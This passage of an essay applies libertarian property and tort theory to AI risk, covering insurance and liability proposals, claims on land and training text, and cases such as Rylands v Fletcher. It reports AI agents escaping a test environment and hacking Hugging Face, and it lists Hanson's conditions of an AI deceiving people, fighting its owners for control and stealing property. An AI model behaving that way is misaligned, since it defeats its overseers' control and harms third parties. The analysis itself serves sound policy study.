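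The exemption is much easier to accept for aircraft than for the virus laboratory. A plane crash kills people in one place, but an escaped virus might kill people everywhere. The reason for banning the bomb was that nobody could confine its effects, and the same is true of the virus. The laboratory's search for a vaccine doesn't help the people who die from a leak. Block and Block already let the size of the danger and the number of people nearby decide which weapons are legal. Extending that test beyond weapons would permit aircraft and still forbid an experiment that could end humanity. They defend the exemption for aircraft by saying that no reasonable person regards an airliner as a weapon. That defence is weaker for advanced AI, because reasonable people disagree about whether it is too dangerous to build.

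A model also differs from both a bomb and a factory. The same model can tutor a child or help someone plan a cyberattack, so its purpose depends partly on the user. Block and Block admit they can't say how far a bomb's trigger must be from the rest of the bomb for ownership to be permissible, and the same question applies to model weights stored apart from the chips needed to run them. Unlike a bomb on a shelf, a model can also take actions that nobody asked for, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

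In that respect, Rothbard's wandering cattle are a closer comparison than either. Under his rule, the owner must pay once the cattle have trampled a neighbour's crops. This works because the damage is small and the neighbour is still alive to claim compensation. More dangerous animals are a harder case for him, since most people would want a tiger's cage inspected before the tiger escapes.

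## Soares's proposal that developers pay everyone they endanger

In *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* (2023), Nate Soares, posting as So8res, argued that AI developers owe money now to every person their work might kill, and that libertarians can demand this payment without giving up any of their principles. Rothbard would make a tiger's owner pay only after the tiger had hurt someone, whereas Soares's proposal would make the owner pay the neighbours while the tiger was still in its cage.

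Soares starts from the rule, accepted by many libertarians, that people should pay for the damage they do to others. When someone causes more damage than they can pay for, the victims bear the rest. Insurance can prevent this when many people run similar risks. Suppose a hundred people each have a 1 percent chance of causing damage worth ten times their wealth. On average one of them will cause it, so the group can cover the damage if each person contributes a tenth of their wealth to a pool. Someone who takes such a risk without insurance keeps the gains if things go well and leaves strangers with most of the loss if they don't. Soares regards that as an indirect form of theft.

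Ordinary liability insurance is useless against extinction, because an insurer would sell the policy very cheaply, knowing that nobody would be alive to make a claim. Soares therefore wants developers to pay each person at risk in advance. This resembles Nozick's third option, compensating everyone exposed to a risk, but Soares describes the payment as a trade, so each person has to prefer the money to avoiding the risk.

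Calling the risk theft denies step 5, but the comparison is not enough to refute it, because a thief ends up with the victim's property, whereas a developer whose model proves harmless has taken nothing. Soares's stronger point is that a company's investors have too little reason to be careful, since they may become very rich if a model succeeds and lose at most what they invested if it kills people. That is a good argument for charging them something, but it doesn't show that imposing the risk violates anyone's rights.

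Soares presented the scheme as an implication of libertarian principles, but doubted that the world had the institutions to run it. Ideally, he thought, people would enforce it by refusing to trade with developers who didn't pay, which would be compatible with step 6 because refusing to trade isn't force. He didn't expect this to happen, so he advocated a worldwide, state-enforced halt to AI development until researchers understood what they were doing. That halt conflicts with step 6 because it relies on force.

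### The price of a small risk of extinction

The writer Scott Alexander, replying to Soares, used a figure of 0.38 percent for the risk of an AI apocalypse before 2100. It dates from 2023 and came from superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. If a life counts as $10 million, as in the earlier arithmetic about Nozick's cut-off, developers together owe each person

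0.0038 × $10,000,000 = $38,000

and owe eight billion people

$38,000 × 8,000,000,000 = $304 trillion.

Alexander's calculation implies that world output is roughly $100 trillion a year, so the bill equals about three years of output. If a life is valued at $1 million, each person would get $3,800 and the total would be $30.4 trillion, or nearly four months of output. No company could pay either sum in advance, so the requirement would work as a ban.

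The lower figure may be closer to what many people would accept, since someone with little money will usually take less for the same risk. But if developers paid each person what they would accept, poor people would get less than rich people for the same chance of death. Trade normally works this way, though paying people unequally fits badly with the idea that everyone has equal rights over their own body.

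Alexander calculated a much smaller bill, about $100 billion a year. He valued the world at 20 years of its output, about $2,000 trillion, and divided 0.38 percent of that ($7.6 trillion) into 77 equal yearly payments. He called the result a vast underestimate because it ignores the value of human life. His valuation works out to only $250,000 per person. On the same schedule, the bill would be about $395 billion a year at $1 million per life and $3.9 trillion at $10 million.

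Yearly instalments also defeat the purpose of paying in advance. If most of the danger falls in the first ten years, someone killed at the end of that time would have received only about an eighth of the money.

Alexander worried that the scheme would charge people for absurdly small risks. At his prices, anyone with a one-in-25-million chance of destroying the world would owe about $1 million a year, though he admitted that his intuitions about such odds might be bad. The charge looks more reasonable per expected death. A one-in-25-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 320 expected deaths, and $1 million a year for 77 years comes to about $240,000 for each. Few people would think that too much to charge a factory expected to kill 320 of its neighbours.

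### Objections to setting a price

People disagree about the probability. At Hubinger's figure of 10 percent, developers would owe $8,000 trillion, 26 times what they would owe at 0.38 percent. Soares suggested that large prediction markets, in which people bet real money on future events, might provide an estimate. But someone who bets on extinction and wins can't collect, so traders who expect it have little reason to bet on it. Alexander thought a cleverer kind of bet might help but couldn't work out how.

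If the payment is a voluntary trade, anyone who refuses every price can veto the project, as Sobel warned. Officials could prevent this by setting a price and making everyone accept it, but people would then be forced to sell their safety.

Multiplying a fixed value per life by the probability of death also becomes less reliable as the risk grows, and probably sets the payment too low when the danger is greatest. A person who would accept $10 for a one-in-a-million chance of death might not accept $1 million for a one-in-ten chance, and almost nobody would sell their life outright.

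Soares would let developers pay partly with a share of the wealth their AI goes on to create. But he noted that another group might offer the same gains a little later and more safely, so the first developer could fairly take credit only for the difference. Alexander thought that allowing such payments made the plan almost worthless. If OpenAI had promised to keep 10 percent of the universe and give humanity the other 90, it could settle its bill by offering 91 percent instead. The extra share would be worth far more than $100 billion, but the danger would be the same. Alexander added that if the scheme refused such payments, it might ban an action with a 0.38 percent chance of destroying the world and a 99 percent chance of creating a permanent utopia.

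Many people might take that gamble for themselves, but a developer's promise doesn't show that they have agreed to it. It also isn't clear who could make a company keep its promise once it controlled an AI that powerful. Paying cash in advance would at least avoid that problem.

A libertarian will also worry about the officials who set the price. Officials who can charge people for harm they haven't done could use the same power against any business they dislike by calling it dangerous. Rothbard similarly complained that a state which may control risk can justify almost anything. Charging only for risks that a business can't insure or pay for would prevent much of this abuse, since a business such as a brewery can usually buy insurance. But officials would still choose the probability used to calculate the charge.

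Extinction would also prevent future people from ever existing, and Soares wasn't sure whether developers owe them anything. A fund for future generations could pay only people who are eventually born, not those whom extinction prevents from existing. A theory based on self-ownership has trouble counting people who never exist, because they have no body or property to protect. If their lives do count, the price could be many times higher than $304 trillion.

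### Charging for accidents that people survive

The economist Robin Hanson and the legal scholar Gabriel Weil would charge developers for smaller accidents, when victims can still sue and companies can pay. Both favour strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it took reasonable care.

Hanson set out his version in *Foom Liability*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself extremely fast, its values change without its owners noticing or acting, and it escapes their control and kills everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than some, and he wanted a policy that would cost little if the risk turned out to be low. Because so many things have to happen for the full scenario to occur, he expects many more near misses, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and fails. His formula for the damages a developer would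 owe is

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*ᴺ

where *H* is the harm to the victims, *M* is a fixed sum above zero and *F* is a multiplier greater than one. *N* is the number of the following conditions that helped cause the harm:

- the AI was improving itself
- it was acting as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
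- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property from people other than its owners

Suppose *M* is $1 million, *F* is 2 and an accident does $9 million of harm. The developer owes $10 million if none of the conditions contributed, $80 million if three did and $2.56 billion if all eight did. Hanson would also require developers to carry insurance so that they could pay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that AI is likely to kill everyone, said he could see the scheme helping if it were enforced worldwide.

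Hanson's formula doesn't require anyone to estimate the probability of extinction, which avoids the worst difficulty in Soares's scheme. But somebody has to choose *M* and *F*, and the formula doesn't ensure that the damages match the danger.

Weil tries to match them directly. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), he imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives or coerces people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, too large for anyone to insure. The expected cost of that risk is

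0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

so each participant receives another $20 million in punitive damages, which are damages beyond the harm suffered.

In this example, the developer pays for the full risk only if every deployment of this kind leads to such a lawsuit. If one in ten does, the developer pays an average of $200 million per deployment for a $2 billion risk, and the jury would have to award ten times as much to make up the difference.

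Weil admits that juries would struggle to estimate the risk, but argues that any policy for reducing AI risk requires such an estimate, and that a jury would at least have seen how the system failed. US law is a bigger obstacle. Courts normally require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, and they resist punitive awards that are many times the compensation. In the example, the ratio is 200 to 1. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules.

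Both proposals depend on a near miss happening before the catastrophe, so they give developers who expect no warning little reason to be careful. Weil concedes this, and also that precautions against small accidents might not reduce the risk of large ones. To partly address these problems, he would require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a model only if it found an insurer or had enough capital of its own. But a model could escape during training, before a rule about deployment applied. Liability in one country may also not apply to developers in another.

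Rothbard could accept the $10 million in Weil's example if the participants proved their case, but not the $2 billion, which is a penalty for a risk that never led to harm. So Weil's proposal also works only if step 5 is false, although it charges no one until an actual injury has occurred.

### Insurance requirements in 2025 and 2026

Mandatory catastrophe insurance for frontier developers appears to be only a proposal so far. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, but the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law caps financial penalties at $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people, according to Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025).

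Another bill, Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes strict liability when a frontier model kills at least 100 people or does $1 billion of property damage, among other triggers. Its summary of the model bill lists no duty to insure, so a developer could owe far more than it could pay, which is the problem Soares began with.

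The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill, would do the reverse by protecting developers from liability for critical harms they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. This protection would also weaken any insurance mandate because, as Weil and Arnold point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), insurance without liability won't make companies bear the costs they impose.

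Several writers do want to require developers to carry insurance or similar cover. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* takes car insurance as its model, because insurers who pay for crashes also fund safety ratings for cars. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require developers to issue catastrophe bonds to get a licence. Investors in these bonds would receive regular payments but could lose their money if a defined catastrophe occurred. A reply to Hanson, also called *Foom Liability*, proposes making the most ambitious laboratories insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage.

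Insurers may be unable to provide the upper end of that range. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that private markets could, with difficulty, bear losses in the low tens of billions of dollars, but that larger disasters, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, are almost uninsurable. The $304 trillion bill is about 10,000 times a loss of $30 billion. Mandatory insurance could therefore compensate the victims of a serious cyberattack, but a law requiring full cover against extinction would ban development in effect, since no developer could buy that cover.

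Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would make AI much safer even within their limits. Cyber insurers had little data, relied on questionnaires and often set premiums by a client's revenue or industry, so improving security saved a client little. There are few enough frontier developers that an insurer could inspect each one closely and might not need to rely on questionnaires, but it would still have no record of past catastrophes from which to set a premium.

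## Land, power and text as inputs to AI that others may partly own

Soares thought developers owed people money for endangering them. Another tradition holds that developers owe people money for using the earth, which belonged to everybody before anyone claimed parts of it as property. Such a debt would be a problem for step 2, the claim that developers acquired their chips, buildings and models justly, even if every model were harmless.

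Under Nozick's entitlement theory, a developer that dealt fairly with its chipmaker could still have a flawed title to its chips because of an injustice that happened much earlier.

Data centres depend on land and other natural resources. Somebody first claimed the land without paying anyone for it. The chips are made from sand and metal ores, the cooling system may draw on a river or an aquifer, and power stations often burn gas or coal to supply the electricity. Buying labour is easier to justify, since on a self-ownership view the workers could sell it as they liked. A language model also needs an enormous amount of human writing. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) cites a projection that AI-related investment will exceed $1 trillion worldwide this year, but most of that presumably pays for machines, buildings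 and work rather than natural resources.

### Locke's proviso and Nozick's weaker version

Locke let people take things from nature only where "enough, and as good" remained for others, a condition philosophers call the Lockean proviso. Land runs out, unlike the river in his example, where one man's drinking doesn't injure the next man, who still has the whole river.

Nozick saw that a strict reading of Locke's proviso, which requires leaving "enough and as good" for others, would invalidate all ownership of land. Suppose Z is the first person to find no land left. Y, who took the last plot, broke the proviso by not leaving enough and as good for Z. X, who took the plot before that, broke it too, because X left Y with nothing that Y could rightly take. The same reasoning applies to each earlier owner, back to A, the first settler.

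Nozick therefore proposed a weaker version, under which people may take a thing if others end up no worse off than if it had stayed unowned. A landless person who can find work and buy food may live much better than anyone could without property, and so has no complaint. The owner of the last water hole in the desert fails this test. Nozick contrasted him with a medical researcher who makes a new drug from chemicals that anyone can buy and sells it only on his own terms. Patients who can't get the drug are no worse off than if he had never made it.

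When Nozick's test is applied to AI, a frontier developer usually looks like the researcher, because people who can't afford its model have lost nothing they would otherwise have had. The developer would look more like the owner of the water hole if its data centre emptied the only aquifer in a dry county. Electricity is harder to classify. A household whose bills rise because of a data centre's demand for power is worse off, but nobody would have had that power for free if the power station had no owner. So the weaker proviso probably leaves step 2 intact for almost everything a data centre uses, except water in some places.

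*"Wilt Chamberlain Revisited" Revisited*, in the journal *Libertarian Papers*, argues that Nozick's version is also closer to what Locke meant. Critics on the left think Nozick's version is too generous to whoever arrives first. Under it, a first settler who doubles a valley's harvest by fencing it can keep the whole increase and leave everyone else as poor as before.

### An equal claim on the earth

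Left-libertarians accept that people own themselves but deny that the first person to claim a piece of nature gets full ownership of it. Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka, in *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant*, describe the view as combining self-ownership with some form of equal ownership of natural resources. They count as natural resources only things that have no moral standing and that no person has transformed. Land, air and minerals in their original state qualify, but a chair or a field cleared for farming does not. The best-known proposal in this tradition is a single tax on the rental value of land, advocated by the nineteenth-century reformer Henry George.

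Equal ownership can affect a developer very differently depending on whether the other owners have a say in how it uses a resource or only a right to payment.

#### Joint ownership and the veto

Under joint ownership, nobody may use a resource without the other owners' agreement. In *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995), the philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined a world of two people, Able and Infirm. Able can grow food, while Infirm can't produce anything. Each owns themselves, and they own the land together. Able can't plant a seed unless Infirm agrees, so Infirm can hold out for a good share of the harvest. Able's talent doesn't help him bargain, because both of them starve without a deal.

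The drawback is that Able owns himself but can do almost nothing without permission. Cohen thought libertarians had little ground to object to this, since they say that a worker without property still owns himself even if he must sell his labour or starve.

If eight billion people owned the earth on these terms, any one of them could stop a training run by refusing to let the developer use land or copper. A developer that went ahead anyway would be trespassing, and the other owners could presumably use force to remove it, so step 6 would fail. But the same person could also stop a hospital or a bakery without giving a reason. Vallentyne and colleagues mention a milder form in which a majority decides. No single person would then have a veto, but a majority could forbid a harmless project as easily as a dangerous one.

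#### Equal shares and the rent

Other left-libertarians let people take resources without others' permission, provided they don't take more than their share. Hillel Steiner would require them to pay each member of society an equal part of what the resources would sell for in a competitive market. Michael Otsuka would limit what each person takes so that everyone has an equally valuable opportunity for a good life. Someone with a disability might therefore be entitled to more than an equal share.

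Steiner's payment could be tiny. Suppose the 5,000-acre data centre proposed in Yellowstone County stood on land worth $10,000 an acre before anyone improved it (a made-up price), and that a fair rent is 5 percent a year. The developer would owe

5,000 × $10,000 × 0.05 = $2.5 million

a year, or about three-hundredths of a cent for each person on Earth. A thousand such sites would bring each person 31 cents. Minerals would add something, but most of a chip's price pays for skill and machinery. A warehouse on the same land would owe the same rent as a data centre training the most dangerous model in the world.

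The charge could be far larger if it were set differently. The legal scholar Barbara Fried (2004), in *Left-Libertarianism*, explains that Vallentyne and the philosopher Allan Gibbard ask what society could have charged if it had owned all natural resources and bargained over their use. Since nobody can run a business without land or materials, society could demand almost the whole profit. A tax that high would drive away most investors in AI and in everything else, but a developer that could still afford to pay would be free to train whatever it liked.

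Otsuka adds a duty to later generations, whose members should find unowned resources at least as valuable as the ones their predecessors acquired. This duty doesn't forbid risking extinction, because it concerns what people leave behind, not whether anyone is there to use it. If an AI system killed everyone but left the land and minerals undamaged, the developer would have met this particular duty.

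### Fried's criticism and the reply

Fried thinks neither half of left-libertarianism is specific enough to settle real disputes. She asks whether someone who blows smoke in your face from two feet away, or who imitates your voice in a commercial, has interfered with your control of your body. Any answer that gives you more rights leaves the other person with fewer. In her view, people have to decide whose interests matter more in each case, and saying that both parties own themselves doesn't help them decide.

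Her objection to the other half is about what counts as "natural". Steiner at first counted only tangible resources such as land. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs counts everything outside a person that affects their chances in life, whether or not people made it, and others who take this broad view count language, art and science. Steiner later added the genetic information in living things, and Van Parijs suggested adding the work ethic that people absorb from their culture. If talent and effort are common property too, self-ownership covers very little. Fried concludes that the theory is "liberal egalitarianism in drag", meaning an ordinary case for equality that borrows libertarian language.

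Vallentyne and colleagues answer that self-ownership has vague edges but a clear core. Owning a hammer doesn't conflict with someone else's ownership of a car, because a person who smashes the car with the hammer uses both and needs permission for both. They happily accept that some left-libertarians are egalitarians. Fried repeated both charges in *Left-libertarianism, once more* (2005). Reiff later set out a fuller version of the theory in *Left Libertarianism for the Twenty-First Century*, partly to answer the complaint that it wasn't distinctive.

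The reply is fairly convincing about self-ownership, and it includes an account of risk that bears directly on step 5. On a strict view, a person putting out a dangerous fire violates a stranger's rights if a chip of stone flies a hundred yards and lightly flicks the stranger's hand. Vallentyne and colleagues prefer a looser view that leaves room for exceptions when at least one of these conditions holds:

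- the chance of physical harm is very small
- the harm would be trivial
- nobody could reasonably have foreseen it
- the act brings enormous benefits to other people

A developer facing Hubinger's estimate can't use the first three, so only the benefits remain. The philosophers' example is avoiding a social catastrophe, a narrower excuse than making a very useful product.

Fried has the stronger argument about the meaning of "natural". Vallentyne and colleagues define the term clearly, but other left-libertarians don't accept their definition, and who has a claim on the writing that developers use to train models depends on which definition is used.

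### Who owns training text

People wrote the text, so it isn't a natural resource as Vallentyne and colleagues define the term. A claim to it has to rest on authorship or on copyright, which the law gives to authors and which they often transfer to publishers.

Fried shows that Locke's argument about mixing labour with things, which seems to favour writers, settles little about what others may do with a text. Herman Melville owned his mind and the paper on which he wrote *Moby-Dick*, but that ownership doesn't determine whether others may publish the novel a year or two hundred years later, lend it to a hundred friends over the internet, or write a sequel. Nor does it determine whether a company may train a model on it. Some libertarians reject copyright altogether because a right to forbid copying also restricts what other people do with their own paper and computers.

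On Van Parijs's broad view, cultural heritage would instead belong to everyone. That would give the public a claim against developers but weaken the claims of living authors, who drew on the same heritage to write their books.

#### The Anthropic settlement

The largest payment to authors so far came from a lawsuit that the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers filed against Anthropic in 2024 over how it had obtained books. Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) reports that Judge William Alsup ruled in 2025 that training AI on copyrighted books was legal, but that Anthropic had wrongly taken millions of books from pirate websites.

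The two sides agreed to settle that August. Araceli Martínez-Olguín, a federal judge in California, approved the terms on 20 July 2026 in her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*. Anthropic pays $1.5 billion for 482,460 books, or about $3,000 each before fees and costs. That is four times the usual statutory minimum of $750, though the law allows up to $150,000 for each work. By April, authors and publishers had claimed 91 percent of the books. The owners of another 1,802 works opted out and kept their right to sue.

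Authors are receiving the money in stages. Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026) put the amount available after fees and expenses at about $2,200 a book, before a final payment of $450 million from Anthropic. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website listed the first payments as expected in the week of 23 November.

The authors give up only their claims over past copying. They can still sue over anything Anthropic does from 25 August 2025 onwards, and over what its models produce at any time. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), the company said it had used none of those files to train its commercially released models.

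This is close to what Nozick meant by rectification, since Anthropic pays the people it wronged and gives up what it wrongly took. But it doesn't stop Anthropic from training another model on books it has bought. Other judges may disagree with Alsup about training, and dozens of similar lawsuits are under way. Even if every author could refuse permission, each refusal would remove only one book from the training data, and the developer could carry on without it.

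### Proposals to share the wealth from AI

Senator Bernie Sanders bases a much larger claim on the same writing. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which he introduced in the US Senate on 18 June, would make AI companies with more than $200 million in yearly AI sales hand half their shares to a public fund. The bill describes AI as "a public resource that derives its economic value from humanity's collective intelligence", including books, songs, computer code and conversations. According to a summary of the bill, the fund would start with an estimated $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year.

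The bill also accuses "a small number of oligarchs" of having essentially stolen the work of hundreds of millions of people. The two complaints don't fit together well. If the companies stole from particular writers, they should repay those writers, as Anthropic is doing. If the text was a public resource, the companies owe the public, but much of the text came from people outside the United States, who would get nothing under the bill. Left-libertarians, who usually apply their principle to the whole world, would have reason to object.

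Other plans would share the money without claiming that the public already owns it. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a public wealth fund to give every citizen a stake in economic growth from AI. Anthropic had raised the idea in 2025 of national funds with stakes in AI. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has separately suggested a 2.5 percent tax on large companies to pay for such a fund. His plan, from a 2021 essay, would also tax privately held land at 2.5 percent, the part closest to Henry George's ideas. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), President Trump has talked of giving "pieces" of the industry to the American public.

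Unlike these plans, Sanders's bill would give the public control as well as money. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and appoint directors, who could put public safety ahead of profit. Half the votes is enough to block any decision that needs a majority of shareholders. Roll Call quotes Sanders as wanting the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no". The commission could use its votes to stop a training run, which a tax on land could not do.

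A government that owned part of the AI companies might not want to restrict them. *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (Kimball, 2026) objects that a public stake would give the government a reason to make sure the companies never fail. Sanders's bill forbids spending the fund on bailouts, but the yearly payments to Americans would still depend on share prices. If the commission blocked a profitable model and the fund lost a fifth of its value, each American could eventually lose about $200 a year. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that AI companies may like public stakes partly as insurance against regulation.

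The bill is unlikely to pass and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The Congressional Research Service notes that if it did pass, companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional.

### A share of the gains and a claim to safety

Paying someone their fair share of rent satisfies their equal claim on the earth, but it doesn't mean they have agreed to be put in danger. If a developer paid full rent on its land and minerals and trained its model only on text its own staff had written, nobody could object to where the model came from. People would still have just as much reason to object if the model might kill them. Conversely, a company that pirated every book it used to build a harmless spelling checker would wrong the writers without endangering anyone.

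A developer with a flawed title to its inputs has a weaker complaint when people interfere, because nobody has a right to keep stolen goods. But the remedy usually covers only the goods or their value. Authors can demand that a company destroy its pirated files, and the public might collect unpaid rent, without either gaining a right to shut down the data centre. Anyone who wants to stop a dangerous training run has to rely on people's rights over their own bodies, which both Nozick and the left-libertarians accept.

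## The reservoir in Rylands v Fletcher and liability for dangerous land use

A developer with perfect title to its land and chips may still have to pay for damage caused by what escapes from its buildings. The leading English case is *Rylands v Fletcher*, which began with a flood in Lancashire in 1860. John Rylands, a mill owner, hired an engineer and contractors to build a reservoir. While digging, the contractors came across old mine shafts that seemed to be full of earth, and didn't find out where they led. When the reservoir was partly full, the water broke through a shaft, ran along disused workings and flooded a coal mine run by Thomas Fletcher.

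Rylands had chosen competent people and knew nothing about the shafts, so he had not been careless himself. A lower court found for him, but the Court of Exchequer Chamber reversed that decision in 1866. Justice Colin Blackburn held that a person who, for his own purposes, brings onto land and keeps there anything likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". The House of Lords agreed in 1868. The rule imposes strict liability, though Blackburn allowed a few excuses, such as the victim's own fault or an act of God.

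Rylands had built the reservoir on Lord Wilton's land with permission, and he was liable because he had collected the water for his own purposes. If a court reasoned the same way about a computing cluster, Anthropic would probably be liable for harm caused by a model it trained on chips rented from SpaceX.

Blackburn also had to explain why the victim of a road accident must prove negligence when Fletcher didn't have to. He said that people who use a road accept some unavoidable risk. Fletcher had accepted none, because he didn't know what his neighbour would do with the land and couldn't control it. The legal scholar George Fletcher's *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) turned this into a general principle that people should pay for harm from risks greater than those their victims impose on them. Drivers endanger one another about equally, but the coal mine posed no comparable danger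 to the reservoir. On that principle, a frontier developer should pay for the harm its models cause, because it imposes greater risks on other people than they impose on it. Railton thought Charles Fried's pool of shared risks was unfair for the same reason.

Under the decision, building a reservoir was not itself wrong, and Rylands could have filled another one provided he paid for any flood damage. This is close to Nozick's option of permitting a risky act and compensating only the people it actually harms. So a defender of the developers can accept the decision and keep step 5, the claim that imposing a risk violates nobody's rights.

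### The pigsty maxim and Coase's objection

Lawyers often connect *Rylands* with a much older maxim, *sic utere tuo ut alienum non laedas*, or "use your own so as not to injure another's". The maxim comes from *Aldred's Case* (1610), in which William Aldred complained that his neighbour had built a pigsty so close to his house that the stench made it unpleasant to live in. Aldred won, although the neighbour's side argued that people shouldn't have noses so delicate that they can't bear the smell of pigs.

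The judges added that Aldred would have had no case if the building had only blocked his view, because a view was a matter of delight rather than necessity. The maxim doesn't explain that difference, since a neighbour who blocked his view would also have injured him in the ordinary sense. The nineteenth-century judge William Erle called it "mere verbiage", because the law lets owners damage their neighbours in some ways but not others, and the maxim doesn't specify which ways are allowed. It has the same gap as step 3, which lets owners do as they like unless they violate someone's rights. Quoting the maxim against a developer shows only that ownership has limits.

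The economist Ronald Coase made a deeper objection in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He pointed out that the harm in a nuisance is reciprocal, because protecting one neighbour harms the other, although people usually describe it as something one does to the other. One of his examples was *Sturges v Bridgman* (1879), in which a confectioner had used noisy mortars in his kitchen for more than twenty years when a doctor built a consulting room against the kitchen wall and sued. The problem arose from both the confectioner's noise and the doctor's decision to build there.

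Suppose the noisy kitchen is worth £500 a year to the confectioner and quiet is worth £300 to the doctor (these figures are invented). If the doctor has a right to quiet, the confectioner can pay him £400 to give it up, and both gain. If the confectioner has a right to make noise, the doctor won't offer enough to stop him. The mortars keep going either way, so the court's decision determines only whether the confectioner pays the doctor. But Coase stressed that this holds only when bargaining costs little. When it costs a lot, the court's decision also determines whether the noise continues.

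No developer could bargain with eight billion people over a training run, so whoever starts with the right to decide whether it goes ahead will probably keep it. Coase was correct that preventing a harm also imposes a loss, in this case on the developer and on anyone its model might have helped. But that doesn't put the two sides on an equal footing. If the police stop a man from punching a stranger, he loses something too, yet nobody thinks the law has to start out neutral between them. Someone who believes in self-ownership has a particularly strong reason to reject that neutrality, because it treats people's rights over their own bodies as just one interest to weigh against others.

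### How English courts narrowed the rule

Later judges narrowed the rule in *Rylands*. In *Read v J Lyons & Co* (1947), an inspector at a munitions factory was injured when a shell exploded, and she sued without alleging negligence. The House of Lords rejected her claim because the rule covered only things that escaped from land the defendant controlled, and the explosion had hurt her inside the factory.

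An AI system can escape more literally than a shell can. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an environment meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face's servers, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. This resembles the reservoir bursting, though not exactly. In *Stannard v Gore* (2012), a fire spread from a business that stored thousands of tyres, and the Court of Appeal held that the rule didn't apply, partly because the tyres had stayed where they were. OpenAI could argue that its model also stayed on the company's own computers and only sent commands over the internet. A judge might well reject that argument because the commands did the damage, but no English court has decided the point.

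*Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994) limited liability under *Rylands* to foreseeable kinds of damage. For years a tannery had spilled small amounts of solvent on its floor. The solvent seeped into the ground and travelled more than a mile to a borehole that supplied drinking water. The House of Lords held that the tannery wasn't liable, because nobody at the time could reasonably have foreseen damage of that kind. This limit would rarely help a frontier developer, since its own researchers have predicted many of the harms.

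The last of these cases, *Transco v Stockport* (2003), concerned how unusual the use of land must be. A council's water pipe to a block of flats leaked, washed away an embankment and left Transco's gas main exposed. Transco lost because piping water to flats is ordinary. Lord Bingham said the rule required an extraordinary and unusual use of land and a thing that would be exceptionally dangerous if it escaped, however unlikely an escape seemed. Running computers is as ordinary as piping water, but only a few companies train models that can find unknown weaknesses in other people's computers, and that activity fits Lord Bingham's description fairly well.

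*Transco* also confirmed that the rule protects interests in land and doesn't cover death or personal injury. So even if a court applied the rule to a frontier model, landowners could recover for damage to their land, but the families of people killed would need another ground, such as negligence. Australia's High Court had gone further in 1994 and absorbed the whole rule into negligence.

### Whether AI is an abnormally dangerous activity

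American courts dropped the focus on land. Many follow the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under its rule, anyone who carries on an "abnormally dangerous activity" is liable for the resulting harm to other people or their property, even if they took the utmost care. Blasting with explosives is the standard example. This strict liability covers only the type of harm that makes the activity dangerous, so a blasting company isn't strictly liable if its parked truck rolls into a fence.

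Section 520 lists six factors for a judge to weigh, and an activity doesn't have to meet them all:

- a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or movable property
- a likelihood that the harm will be great
- an inability to eliminate the risk by taking reasonable care
- how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage
- how inappropriate the activity is to the place where it happens
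- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community

No US court is known to have applied these factors to a frontier model, so the analysis below relies on the factors themselves and on scholars' arguments about how they apply.

The degree of risk depends on which harm a judge considers. The evidence is much better for computer intrusion than for extinction, on which Hubinger and the sceptics disagree. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But section 520 concerns harm to people, land or movable property, and copying files may harm none of these. In *Intel v Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that unwanted use of a company's computers wasn't a trespass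 to its property unless it damaged them or impaired how they worked. An intrusion that shut down a hospital would count as harm under section 520 much more clearly than one that only read its records.

The second factor is easier for the developer's critics, because the harms people fear most from these models are enormous.

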